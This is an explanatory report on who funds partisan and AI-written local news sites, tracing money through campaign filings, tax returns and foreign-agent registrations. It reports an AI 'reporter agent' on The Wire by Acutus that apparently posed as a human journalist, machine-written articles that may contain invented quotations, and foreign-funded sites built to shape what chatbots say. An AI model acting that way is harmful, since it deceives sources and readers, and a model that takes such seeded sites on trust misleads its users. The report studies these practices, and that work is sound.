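| Franklin News Foundation and Institute for Citizen-Focused Service | nonprofits | $1.3 million together | marketing and public relations |
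| People Who Play by the Rules PAC | committee | $1.18 million | website, text messages, consulting |
| Saving Arizona PAC | committee | just under $250,000 | mostly printing and postage |
| Defend Texas Liberty PAC | committee | $57,075 | advertising |

The largest payer in the table, the Metric Media Foundation, is part of the network. It received money from donors and passed most of it on to the companies that run the sites. Excluding that transfer, outside organisations paid about $9 million. The foundation's own donors in those two years are unknown. An earlier funder, Donors Trust, which channels money from conservative donors, gave it $1.27 million in 2020 but nothing afterwards.

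The committees' reports name individual donors. Richard Uihlein, who owns the shipping-supply company Uline, gave $42 million to People Who Play by the Rules and was the largest donor to Restoration PAC. The investor Peter Thiel largely funded Saving Arizona, and the oil executive Tim Dunn largely funded Defend Texas Liberty. But the four committees account for only about $3.3 million, or a quarter, of the total. The rest came from nonprofits, whose tax returns do not show who gave the money.

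Those returns also came too late to inform voters. Just before the 2022 midterm elections, the Tow Center could report only $1.6 million in payments to the network, in CJR's *‘Pink slime’ network gets $1.6M election boost from PACs* (2022). It had not yet found any payment from Saving Arizona, although the committee had bought pages in the network's Grand Canyon Times. The later analysis found that the committee had paid Advantage Informatics, a company the 2022 article had not listed among the network's operators. Failing to find a payment is therefore weak evidence that nobody paid, especially when the network has many companies.

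### Matching payments to articles

The researchers first had to show that the companies receiving the money belonged to the network. Salvo Page, which received the $4.6 million, is registered in Delaware, and its authorised person is Brian Timpone, the network's co-founder. It shares an address with two other companies in the network, and the same address is the return address on printed copies of the Buckeye Reporter, a Metric Media paper mailed to voters in Ohio.

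They then compared the payers' candidates and causes with what the sites published:

- **Arizona.** Two printed editions of the Grand Canyon Times carried pages paid for by Saving Arizona and promoted its candidate, Blake Masters. The committee's payments were mostly for printing and postage. This is the closest match, because the newspaper itself disclosed the payer.
- **Illinois.** People Who Play by the Rules paid Pipeline Media $10,000 for a "website" during its campaign against Governor J.B. Pritzker. New anti-Pritzker sites, at least one with the committee's copyright notice, shared servers and analytics accounts with the network's news sites.
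- **Texas.** More than 50 stories about Donald Huffines, a candidate for governor, appeared on 16 sites in January and February 2022. Defend Texas Liberty, which supported him, paid Pipeline Advisors in March for "advertising". The researchers could not establish that the sites had covered any of its other candidates.

No record links a payment to a particular article. The Texas match is the weakest of the three because the advertising could have been something other than the articles, and the network might have favoured Huffines anyway. The network also published hundreds of stories citing four conservative organisations, including the Heritage Foundation, but the researchers found no public record of payments from any of them. Favourable coverage alone would have pointed to the wrong payers, or to payers whose payments don't appear in public records.

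Timpone and Dunn did not respond to the Tow Center. Lawyers for Bradley Cameron, the network's other co-founder, said in 2022 that Pipeline Advisors had never received PAC money and had no relation to Pipeline Media. Filings by two committees show payments to Pipeline Advisors. The lawyers did not respond when CJR asked about the discrepancy.

The stories in this analysis were automated, but not evidently by a language model. One headline read "Democrat support in Jasper rises -3%", a mistake typical of software that inserts numbers into a fixed sentence.

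### The press exemption

Under a rule called the press exemption, US law does not treat a newspaper's endorsement as a campaign contribution. A political committee that printed the same endorsement on a flyer would have to state who paid for it. The exemption also covers online news sites. An exempt site does not have to label its political articles as paid communications or file financial reports with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law.

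Napoli (2025), in *Distinguishing Journalism from Political Influence Operations*, explains the FEC's test:

1. The commission asks whether the organisation is a press entity, meaning that it regularly produces news stories, commentary or editorials.
2. It asks whether a party, committee or candidate owns or controls the organisation, and whether the activity in question is a legitimate press function, such as covering a story.

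An outlet under political control can still qualify, but only if its articles are genuine news accounts and its campaign coverage gives opposing candidates reasonably equal space. Independent outlets don't have to balance their coverage.

A committee that pays an exempt site still has to report the payment, which is why the payments to Metric Media's companies were visible. But if the money comes from a nonprofit, the exemption removes one of the few other records where it might have appeared.

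Two complaints show how the test works. The first concerned LGIS, the Illinois publisher in the Metric Media network. Its papers first arrived in voters' mailboxes just before the 2016 election and reproduced a congressional candidate's campaign material. LGIS's owner also chaired a political committee. The FEC dismissed the complaint in 2019 because it did not have enough information about who owned and controlled the publications. Napoli objects that the commission has the power to obtain that information, and that the decision rewards operators who make their ownership hard to trace.

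The second complaint was about Courier Newsroom, a network of sites with ties to the Democratic Party. The FEC dismissed it in 2022, partly because the sites published both political and non-political stories. Napoli argues that reading a website is too superficial a check, but does not argue that the dismissal was wrong.

A language model can write any number of non-political stories at almost no cost, so a site in an AI-written network could publish a hundred pieces about recipes and road closures for each one about a candidate and look like a regular news outlet. As of January 2025, the FEC had not addressed whether AI-generated articles help a site qualify as a press entity.

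Napoli proposes examining a site's output over time, at least for outlets under political control. A study of Metric Media that he co-wrote found that human-written stories surged on its sites in states where the 2020 result was in dispute, then fell by 64 to 95 per cent once Congress had certified the election. An AI-written site could avoid such a pattern by publishing steadily all year. A stricter test would also put honest newspapers at risk, because the government would be judging whose journalism is genuine. Napoli advises against requiring a minimum number of articles because it could exclude small newsrooms.

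### Star Spangled Media

Star Spangled Media, a company behind two Democratic-leaning sites, asked a regulator for the exemption. Its first site, the Main Street Sentinel, published for less than a year around the 2022 midterms. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Meta's Ad Library estimates that the site spent $1,412,891 on ads, which appeared on screens at least 108 million times, almost all in Michigan. The library was little help in finding the funder because the ads were labeled only "Paid for by The Main Street Sentinel". NewsGuard did not find that name on any state business register.

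In 2024 Star Spangled Media returned with the Morning Mirror. A law firm led by Marc Elias, a prominent Democratic election lawyer, asked Arizona's campaign finance regulator to confirm that the state's disclosure law did not apply to the company. Semafor's *Top Democratic lawyer backs mysterious news site* quotes the firm's argument that the company was for-profit and treated grants from nonprofits interested in its type of coverage as ordinary commercial income. If the regulator had agreed, the company could have spent nonprofit money on stories about candidates without reporting where the money came from.

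The regulator declined to decide whether the site's political articles were journalism or campaign spending, because the site had published too little, and revealed too little about its editing, for the regulator to tell. It did accept that the site met the criteria for a news entity and, based on the company's own statements, that no party, committee or candidate owned or controlled it.

The Tow Center's findings in CJR's *Star Spangled Media petitioned lawmakers for press status* (2024) suggest a link to Forward Majority, a super PAC that supports Democrats in state legislative races. The evidence varies in strength:

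- **Districts.** The Morning Mirror bought ads about candidates in 34 districts in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and 29 of these were among Forward Majority's 31 targets there. If the site had picked 34 of the three states' 533 districts at random, about two would have matched. But Forward Majority had published its list in April 2024, before the ads began, and any Democratic group would favour close races.
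- **File names.** On the website of SBDigital, the agency that managed the ads, 22 draft ads contained images whose file names began with "FwdMaj". This is much harder to explain without some connection, although the agency might have reused pictures made for another client.
- **Payments.** Forward Majority's Michigan committee paid SBDigital about $1.5 million in 2022, close to the Sentinel's ad spending. But it made the payments between 16 September and 28 October, and the Sentinel had been advertising since February. The money could have paid for the committee's own ads.

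CJR considers the overlap too great to be a coincidence but acknowledges that it does not disprove the company's statements to the regulator. Forward Majority and SBDigital did not respond to its questions. A person familiar with the Morning Mirror told Semafor that it was editorially independent and that no campaign, party or political action committee controlled it. No one has yet proven who funds the two sites, and neither investigation reported that AI wrote the articles.

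The lawyers' letter suggests looking next at nonprofits' tax returns, which might list any grants to the company a year or two after they were made.

### Lincoln Media and Restoration News

Tax returns show how much money a media operation takes in and spends, but usually not who provided it. The Lincoln Media Foundation promotes right-leaning sites with local-sounding names. It is an affiliate of the Lincoln Club, a conservative donor group in California. The Markup's *It was John Wayne’s political club* reports that the foundation's revenue grew from a little over $400,000 in the fiscal year ending in 2021 to nearly $4 million in the year ending in 2024. The 2024 return was still the latest available when the 2026 campaign was under way. In a promotional video, the foundation claims 27 publications in seven states.

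Some of these sites, such as The Angeleno and the Keystone Courier, disclosed deep in their privacy policies that they were Lincoln Media projects, but the California Courier did not. According to The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election*, the Courier spent more than $80,000 on Meta ads from 2021 onwards without stating who owned or funded it. One of its writers described himself online as a content creator for the Lincoln Media Foundation, and its Facebook page promoted the foundation's documentary about a Los Angeles fire an hour after the foundation did.

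These clues make a connection likely, but neither shows that the foundation paid the site. The club, the foundation and the Courier did not answer requests for comment. A Meta spokesperson said that the sites linked to the organisation were not breaking Meta's rules on inauthentic activity. The Markup did not establish that any of the sites used AI to write articles.

Restoration News is a simpler case because its funder is open about the connection. CJR's *Inside Restoration News, a Political Nonprofit's 'Newsroom'* (2026) found in tax records that Restoration of America, the nonprofit that had paid Salvo Page, spent $2 million on the site in 2024. Human writers produce the articles and use methods such as public records requests, but several people they wrote about said nobody had contacted them first. Metric Media's sites often cite Restoration News, so its stories also reach readers through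 an automated network.

Linking the nonprofit to a person again requires inference. Restoration of America does not list its donors, but its affiliated political committee does, and Uihlein is the committee's main funder. It is reasonable to suspect that he also supports the nonprofit, but the committee's reports don't show how much of the $2 million was his. Dan Curry, the site's chief strategy officer, defended its work as "well-researched news the corrupt liberal media refuses to cover" and said critics attacked it because it was effective.

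### Foreign-agent filings

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign client to register with the Justice Department. Their filings can contain far more than the other records. The department's *Exhibit B to Registration Statement* instructs registrants to attach every written agreement with the client and describe any oral one. Registrants also submit copies of what they publish and report on their activities every six months, as a contractor working for Israel's tourism ministry did in a *Supplemental Statement* (2026).

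*Israel Is Funding AI Chatbot Propaganda* (Thakker, 2026), published by the news outlet Zeteo on 22 September, reported that Israel was paying for a website called IsraelFact. The site's headlines are questions, such as how many Muslims live in Israel, and Thakker thinks its purpose is to influence chatbots. The filings confirm the central claim but not every detail.

| Zeteo's report | What the filings show |
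|---|---|
| Israel pays for the site | Confirmed |
| The site is part of a $1 million effort | Two invoices add up to $1 million, but they do not cover this site alone |
| It published at least 119 articles in a month | The number of filings cannot settle this |
| It seems intended to influence chatbots | The stated aim is to "educate the U.S. public" |

The proof of funding is in the footer of a copy of IsraelFact's article *What Did Israel’s 1950 Absentee Property Law Do to Palestinian Land* (2026). It states that Piro, an American marketing firm, distributes the material for Havas Media Germany, which acts for LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency. Piro (2026) had named the same client in its registration papers that June. The article is dated 21 August and reached the Justice Department two days later, whereas Restoration of America's payments took a year or more to become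 public.

404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes filings that include two invoices, for $900,000 and $100,000, which add up to the $1 million. Piro also runs the Hanover Institute, a supposed think tank that publishes similar articles under the same arrangement. The public figures don't show how the money was divided between the two sites.

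The article count is harder to check because a filing may contain more than one article. The Jerusalem Post reported that Hanover released over 30 data reports on both 12 and 13 August. The FARA register shows only one Piro filing on 13 August and one on 14 August, numbered consecutively. Either Piro combined many reports in each filing or it did not file them all promptly.

The claim about chatbots is a well-supported inference. Piro advertises a service that shapes how AI models describe a client, and Hanover's site includes a file that makes its pages easier for language models to read. Another contractor's filings are explicit about this aim. According to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*, Israel's contract with Clock Tower X, run by former Trump campaign manager Brad Parscale, pays for websites meant to affect how GPT-type chatbots frame their answers. The firm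 has set up at least 11 such sites, and each discloses that it acts for Israel. Parscale denied running a foreign influence campaign and said the filings showed his commitment to transparency.

404 Media ran three Hanover articles through the AI detector Pangram, which labelled everything except the bibliographies as AI-written. That is strong evidence for those three articles, but no one has published a comparable test of IsraelFact or the Clock Tower X sites. A shared contractor and a similar format make AI writing on IsraelFact plausible, though unproven. Hanover says it leaves out authors' names because readers should judge the sources and because the subject attracts harassment.

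Piro and Clock Tower X both registered and put notices on their sites, so these filings confirm a funder they had already disclosed. The register is much less useful against operators who illegally fail to register. It also leaves out groups that promote a foreign government's interests with American money. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained US foreign policy, notes that pro-Israel organisations such as AIPAC do not have to register because Americans fund them and they nominally act independently of Israel.

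## Who was behind the AI-written site The Wire by Acutus?

Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm, probably ran The Wire by Acutus, but nobody has admitted running the site and no published record names its owner. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict regulation of AI, allegedly paid for it. The super PAC has since said that one of its vendors used Acutus, but it did not name the vendor or mention payment. OpenAI's president and some of OpenAI's investors finance Leading the Future, but no public record shows a payment from OpenAI itself.

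Acutus launched on 29 December 2025 and published 94 articles in less than four months, on subjects from nuclear energy to Senate races. Unlike the Metric Media network, it was a single site, but it offered its stories to all other publishers as a wire service.

Nearly everything known about The Wire by Acutus comes from one investigation, Tyler Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, which appeared in the online publication Model Republic on 24 April 2026. Johnston is executive director of The Midas Project, an AI safety nonprofit, according to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*. The nonprofit investigates AI companies and runs Model Republic. Johnston has a personal dispute with the people he wrote about. A few weeks before the article, he had linked Leading the Future's websites to a Republican consulting firm, and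 he says the same political operation targeted him through an anonymous Twitter account that posted AI-generated tweets.

Anyone with a browser could check his evidence about how the site worked, so his position matters little for that part. It matters more for the funding, where he had to interpret the evidence.

### A reporter nobody could find

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI advocacy group Encode, received an email from someone using the name Michael Chen, asking for comment on a story about an AI bill in Tennessee. The email already gave the article's full title, framed the subject in a loaded way and offered only a written Q&A. It came from a generic address, and Johnston found no reporter of that name connected with the site. Pangram labelled the email fully AI-generated, but that is weak evidence by itself, because a real reporter might also use a chatbot to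 draft an email.

PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, wrote in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* that Chen had also contacted it, in February, about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, did give Acutus his views, and wrote on LinkedIn that it was "a production of a number of independent journalists". The article quoting him was about skills-based hiring and appeared eight days before a bill on that subject went to the House floor.

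Johnston then ran all 94 articles through Pangram. It labelled 69 per cent (65 articles) fully AI-generated, 28 per cent (26) partly AI-generated, and the other three human-written. False positives would barely change this result, since even a 1 per cent rate would wrongly flag only about one of the 94 articles. The three articles labelled human-written might be AI-generated ones that Pangram missed, and the 26 mixed ones could be AI-generated stories with a real person's quotation pasted in.

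### The editing screen in the page code

The website was a React application, which sends much of its program to the visitor's browser. In that code, Johnston found parts of the operator's private editing screen. One form had a field called "AI Background Context", for information the AI should use in the story, and another for questions that an "AI interviewer" could ask. A button labelled "Generate Story Draft" turned the form into an article, and a second button produced a new version. Johnston calls his account of the process a best guess, but the label on the first button strongly supports it.

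A separate public web address returned the site's whole story database, including the internal record of how each article was made. Software had checked the drafts for Associated Press style, accurate quotations, sources and facts, and proposed corrections. The record showed when someone, presumably a person, dealt with each correction. The median time from the first to the last was 44 seconds, and publication followed a median of 10 seconds later.

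Those 44 seconds exclude any reading before the first correction, so someone may have read the drafts, but hardly anyone can have stopped mid-review to call a source. Of the 94 published stories, 42 still had an overall verdict of "needs_revision" from the software. Johnston infers that the operator published articles that its own system had marked as unready. That is the natural reading, but he does not report whether the verdict changes once someone accepts the corrections. If the verdict stays the same, some of the 42 may have been corrected before publication.

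Johnston concludes that Michael Chen was a program that contacted people by itself. The code refers to a "reporter agent" that uploads interviews. However, the message he quotes is the default text for a page with no interviews yet, which shows what the operator had built but not whether it was used. A person could have sent machine-written emails as Chen. Either way, Calvin and Fuller were not dealing with the reporter they had reason to expect.

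Many of the other quotations in Acutus articles came from existing web pages. Some were attributed to unnamed Republican Senate staff or strategists, several of them supposedly close to the leadership, and these neatly fitted each article's argument. Johnston suspects that someone fed them into the system. The model might also have made them up, as models had apparently done in some of the newspaper articles that Russell and colleagues checked.

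### Five links from the articles to the money

To get from machine-written articles to a super PAC's bank account, Johnston's argument needs five links. Documents support part of each one.

| Link | What is on record | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| A language model wrote the articles | Page code, review logs, detector results | Almost nothing |
| Novus ran the site | Its client list, its president's posts, a quotation from him in an article | That the firm was the operator and not a customer |
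| Targeted Victory hired Novus | Novus names it as a client | What the work was, and for whom |
| Targeted Victory has ties to Leading the Future | A co-founder of the firm runs the super PAC with a partner | That the firm hired Novus on the super PAC's behalf |
| Leading the Future paid for articles | Its statement that a vendor used Acutus | Which vendor, which articles and whose money |

### The case against Novus

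Johnston reports no shared server, advertising account or certificate connecting Acutus to Novus, so the second link rests on people and subjects.

He found only four posts on X that linked to the site. Patrick Hynes, the president of Novus, wrote one, about the Senate candidate Scott Brown, and retweeted another. Hynes is based in New Hampshire, and Acutus published a surprising amount about New Hampshire and Maine for a site that claimed no regional focus. Hynes supports Brown's opponent in the 2026 race, and Acutus ran a piece critical of Brown. None of this is conclusive, since a New Hampshire Republican might well come across and share an article about a Republican candidate in his state.

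The site's subjects also match the interests of some of Novus's clients. On 24 January Acutus published an article attacking pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers, ten days before President Trump signed a law reforming them. PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' trade group, had lobbied for that law and is on Novus's public client list. The article did not quote anyone from PhRMA, but the site's internal source log listed "PhRMA statements". An AI model collecting material on the subject could have found such statements on its own, so the log is only weak evidence that PhRMA supplied them.

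The article that most strongly suggests Hynes was involved quotes him, speaking for Novus. He praised the New Hampshire governor's housing policy for "cutting red tape", a position favored by the state's home builders' association, another Novus client. If Hynes ran the site and was short of experts, he had an obvious reason to quote himself. But Acutus copied many quotations from existing pages, so this one may have been copied too, and Johnston does not say whether Hynes had said the same thing elsewhere.

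More than a third of the articles read to Johnston like paid advocacy. They favoured drug makers, the cryptocurrency lobby, property trade groups, cinema owners, the gas and data-centre industries and several Republican Senate campaigns. A client list would explain this mixture better than any editorial outlook, and by the odds argument an odd combination of positions is much stronger evidence than a party line. However, Johnston names only drug makers and home builders as appearing both in the articles and on Novus's client list. A proper test would count how many favoured interests are Novus clients and how many clients never appear. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* overstates the overlap when it says that almost all 94 articles supported issues and companies that Novus represents.

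Hynes had also run a news outlet before, NH Journal, which he founded with other Republican operatives in 2010. The Hill later reported that people in New Hampshire doubted its independence. This history makes Acutus less surprising, but it is not evidence about who built it.

Novus is still the best candidate, because no other named firm fits the posts, the region and the clients. The main alternative is that another company ran Acutus and Novus was one of its customers. Unlike the South Florida Standard, Acutus has no page code pointing to one firm, and nobody has admitted to being behind it. Neither Johnston's article nor the later reports by Futurism, Tom's Hardware and Plagiarism Today include a reply from Novus.

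### From Novus to the super PAC

Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, is the third name on Novus's client list. Novus published the list itself, so the relationship is well documented, but Johnston does not report what Novus did for the firm, or when. Targeted Victory has many clients of its own. In 2022 the Washington Post reported on the firm's work for Meta, which had allegedly hired it to turn the American public against TikTok, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. If Targeted Victory did order articles from Novus, any of its clients might have wanted them.

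The fourth link is much firmer. Zac Moffatt, a co-founder of Targeted Victory, runs Leading the Future with Josh Vlasto, a Democratic operative. Johnston calls Moffatt the firm's chief executive, but Transformer reported in 2025 that he had become a global chair at its parent company, Stagwell. Nathan Leamer, who heads the super PAC's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, is a former vice-president of Targeted Victory, and company filings list another former manager of the firm as the nonprofit's president. These connections establish that the same people have worked together, but they do not show a payment.

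Before anyone replied to the article, the funding claim depended on every uncertain link being true. Suppose, to use invented figures, there was a 70 per cent chance that Novus ran Acutus, the same chance that Targeted Victory had hired Novus for Leading the Future and not for someone else, and the same chance that the work included Acutus articles. The chance of all three would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, so the claim would be more likely false than true even though each link was plausible.

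The site's articles about AI give a slight clue to who was behind it. There were some 14 of them, about 15 per cent of its output. They cast doubt on Anthropic, criticised states that regulate AI, and blamed journalists and activists for recent violence against OpenAI. One attacked John Sherman, a broadcaster and AI safety advocate, for comments about burning down data centres. It listed the clients of his unrelated video firm and reported that Acutus had asked each of them whether they would keep working with him.

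Leading the Future's operatives made similar arguments, but so did others who wanted lighter regulation. Transformer mentions the American Innovators Network, another group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed state AI laws in Illinois and New York. Even if Leading the Future's money paid for all 14 articles, the other 80 were on different subjects, so it would be more accurate to call the group one of several customers than the site's funder.

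### What Leading the Future admitted

The super PAC Leading the Future responded on social media that it did not use the platform and had not known of it until it saw the article, according to the publication Obsolete. It added that, as far as it could tell, a "third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", and that it had stopped working with the vendor.

This is the most important evidence since April because it does not depend on Johnston's chain. A company that Leading the Future had hired did use Acutus. The super PAC presumably stopped working with the vendor because it had used the site for its work, although this is not explicit in the reply, which does not include the vendor's name. The vendor could have been Novus, hired either directly or through Targeted Victory. If it was Targeted Victory itself, it would be harder to believe that a super PAC run by that firm's co-founder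 knew nothing.

Leading the Future described Acutus as a "platform" that a vendor "used", wording that would fit a service with several customers at least as well as a site that Novus owned.

Obsolete goes further and says Johnston caught Build American AI paying the contractor, but the super PAC's reply does not establish that. It is quite possible that Johnston and Leading the Future are both mostly right. The super PAC could have paid a vendor a general fee, and the vendor could have spent some of it on articles that the super PAC's leaders did not know about.

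### OpenAI's president is not OpenAI

The donation records support the statement by Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, that OpenAI's president and its investors bankrolled Leading the Future. Johnston and PauseAI made broader claims than the records support. Johnston's headline refers to "OpenAI's super PAC", and near the end he writes that the company itself now appears to be funding a fake news organisation. PauseAI then wrote that the trail of ownership appeared to lead back to OpenAI.

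OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, each gave the super PAC $12.5 million in 2025, according to FEC records cited by Gizmodo. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in OpenAI, have given $25 million each. The super PAC and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by its first filing of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, so the Brockmans' share was less than a fifth.

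In *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, Futurism reporter Landymore called the links to the company circumstantial and "not a smoking gun". OpenAI did not answer Futurism. On 1 June the company published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which said that it had never donated to a super PAC, that the Brockmans supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that it did not direct the group or have any insight into its operations. It also rejected astroturfing (disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one). The statement did not mention Acutus.

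Leamer had given a different account a month earlier. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that he said in a text message on 3 May that OpenAI was one of four entities that funded his project. He later added that the "corporate funders all have a say", although they dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto. A spokesperson for Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

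Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. He also said that Leading the Future funds Build American AI, so the Brockmans' money could have reached his group without a direct donation from them. That route is hard to check. Axios's report on the first quarter and its *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* together list $33 million in transfers from Leading the Future to its affiliates in the first half of 2026, none of it to Build American AI. The money could have moved in 2025, or donors could have given directly to the nonprofit, which does not have to name them.

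OpenAI is not completely separate from the super PAC either. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, was among those who advised on setting up Leading the Future, though OpenAI says he has no involvement now. Transformer also noticed that Build American AI, which had campaigned for federal law to override state rules, endorsed an Illinois AI safety bill shortly after OpenAI did. That might be a sign of OpenAI's influence, but the bill had already passed by then, and lobbyists often accept a law they can no longer stop.

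### Another vendor, and a missing paper trail

In June, days after OpenAI's statement, Build American AI admitted that an "outside vendor" was behind several anonymous X accounts exposed by The Midas Project and the journalist Taylor Lorenz. It was the second time in about two months that the same political operation had blamed undisclosed AI-policy messaging on a contractor. Lorenz had also reported on a campaign that paid influencers to spread anti-China messages. The agency that ran it said it reported directly to Vlasto, which makes it harder to believe that contractors always worked unsupervised. But that was a different campaign, and the agency's statement is not evidence that Vlasto knew about Acutus.

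Campaign finance reports are unlikely to settle the matter. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint with the FEC against Think Big and American Mission, two super PACs in the Leading the Future network. Its *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* gives the figures:

| Super PAC | Company it reported paying | Share of its spending | Amount |
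|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Lantern Production Consultants LLC | 96.8% | over $6.4 million |
| American Mission | Summit Ridge Media Group LLC | 94.4% | over $4.1 million |

Both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began spending millions on advertising. Both list mail centres as their official locations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center argues that the companies passed the money on to established firms and that the law requires a committee to name such subcontractors. By late October the network had put more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

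The complaint is only an allegation, and nothing connects either company with Acutus. But it means a search of these reports for "Novus" or "Targeted Victory" could return no results even if one of the companies had received the money.

Plagiarism Today found that Acutus was still online but had published nothing new since Johnston's article. The complete stop suggests that the operator gave up because of the exposure, since the site could have kept publishing stories for its other customers if it had lost only one. The stop therefore doesn't show how much of the work Leading the Future's vendor had ordered.

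### What would prove the payment

A few records would be enough to replace the remaining inferences:

- **The vendor's contract and invoices.** An invoice to Leading the Future or Build American AI that mentions Acutus would prove payment. An invoice for "communications services" would prove only that the vendor had worked for them.
- **Acutus's account records.** These might show who created each topic and what that person typed into the background field. They could also settle whether Novus ran the platform or just had a login.
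- **Bills for the domain and hosting.** These would probably identify the operator, though not its customers.
- **Build American AI's tax return for 2026.** It might name the vendor, though probably not before 2027 or 2028, and not if the vendor's fee was small.
- **Messages between the vendor and the super PAC.** Only these could show whether Moffatt or Vlasto knew about the articles, because an invoice can prove that money moved without proving that anyone at the top knew what it bought.

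## Do these sites reach people, directly or through chatbots?

Available measurements suggest that few people visit these sites directly. Their stories reach more people when politicians, influencers or paid advertisements spread them, and chatbots repeat some of them. In experiments, readers were about as likely to believe machine-written propaganda as human-written propaganda, but there is no direct evidence that a network of such sites has changed an election.

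### Visits and advertising

The best figures come from the 2020 US election, two years before ChatGPT. Researchers at Stanford, working with Priyanjana Bengani of the Tow Center, analysed American adults' web browsing in the months around the vote. Local News Initiative's *As ‘pink slime’ aims to fill local news vacuum, is anyone reading?* (2023) reports that only 3.7 per cent of them visited a pink slime site, while 36.4 per cent visited a local news site and 39.1 per cent a known misinformation site. The heaviest reader of pink slime opened ten articles. Well over half of the pink slime stories were routine items on subjects such as petrol prices, and nobody in the sample read any of those.

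Browsing data don't include anyone who saw a headline on social media or received a printed copy by post. There also seems to be no comparable study of AI-written networks, and most traffic figures for them come from the operators. Drew Chapin's claim works out to about 2,600 visitors per site. Brown Brothers Media, which makes its money from advertising and so benefits from a high figure, claimed 50 million page views a month.

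Sites can pay for ads to reach people they would not attract on their own. NewsGuard counted $3.94 million in Meta ads from four networks during the 2022 midterm campaign, according to Pima County Public Library's *A Particular Kind of Disinformation*. The Main Street Sentinel's ads appeared more than ten times for each of Michigan's roughly ten million residents, but Meta's count includes times when people scrolled past them.

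CopyCop relies on other people's audiences to reach readers. In June 2024 Recorded Future found that the network's new AI-generated articles had received almost no amplification on social media. In September 2025 the company judged that the network's targeted stories regularly drew high engagement, with help from pro-Russian influencers. The findings are compatible because the first concerns the bulk of rewritten news articles, while the second mainly concerns planted stories.

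DC Weekly, a fake American news site whose methods later reappeared on Dougan's network, helped spread a planted story falsely claiming that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that tens of thousands of social media users repeated the claim, including members of the US Congress.

Stories from domestic sites occasionally spread widely too. In May 2022, Metric Media's West Cook News falsely reported that a high school near Chicago was introducing race-based grading. The school denied it, but the story spread through social media and national conservative outlets. Penny Muse Abernathy of Northwestern University told Local News Initiative that this is the purpose of such sites, which need one provocative story to catch on rather than regular readers. Nikki Usher of the University of San Diego replied that these successes are as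 rare as viral local stories in general.

### Do readers believe the articles?

The first large experiment used GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021 for *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They took six articles from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each subject. They then asked respondents whether they agreed with each article's main claim, and compared the answers of people who had read an article on the subject with those of people who had not.

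| What respondents had read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from a better-written prompt | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each subject, from the better prompt | 52.7% |

The AI-generated articles had most of the effect of the originals, even without editing. But some of the claims were obscure, such as one that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall. Few respondents are likely to have held firm views on that, so they were probably easier to persuade than voters who have known about a candidate for years.

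Wack and colleagues studied DC Weekly, a site that began using AI on 20 September 2023. Before then, it copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. Afterwards, it had an OpenAI model rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. In the 22,889 articles the researchers collected from April to November, daily output after the switch was about 2.4 times as high as in the site's busier months before it. They acknowledge that the operators may have changed other things at the same time.

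An experiment showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine from DC Weekly, ten from before the site switched to AI and ten from after. Each person read articles from only one period. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their main claims. The older ones raised it slightly more, but that difference could easily be chance. The site's perceived credibility differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (P = 0.513), so the true difference is very probably below 0.05 in either direction. AI therefore let the operators publish far more without a noticeable loss of credibility. The experiment did not compare DC Weekly with a genuine newspaper.

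In a survey experiment reported in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025), participants generally trusted AI-written articles as much as human-written ones, and in some cases more when the articles contained toxic language.

Teaching readers to spot these sites seems to help only a little. Kevin DeLuca and colleagues at Yale showed participants real news sites and algorithmically produced ones, and gave some of them a tip sheet on checking bylines and looking up information about a site. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Pink slime alert*, 46 per cent of those without the sheet preferred the algorithmic site, compared with 41 per cent of those with it. The magazine does not give the number of participants, so it is unclear whether chance could explain the difference. Some people may also have preferred a site because it had fewer ads, not because they believed it. Checking bylines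 also works badly against a site like the Ashland Daily Tidings, which listed eight contributors and an owner.

### Why a site without readers can matter

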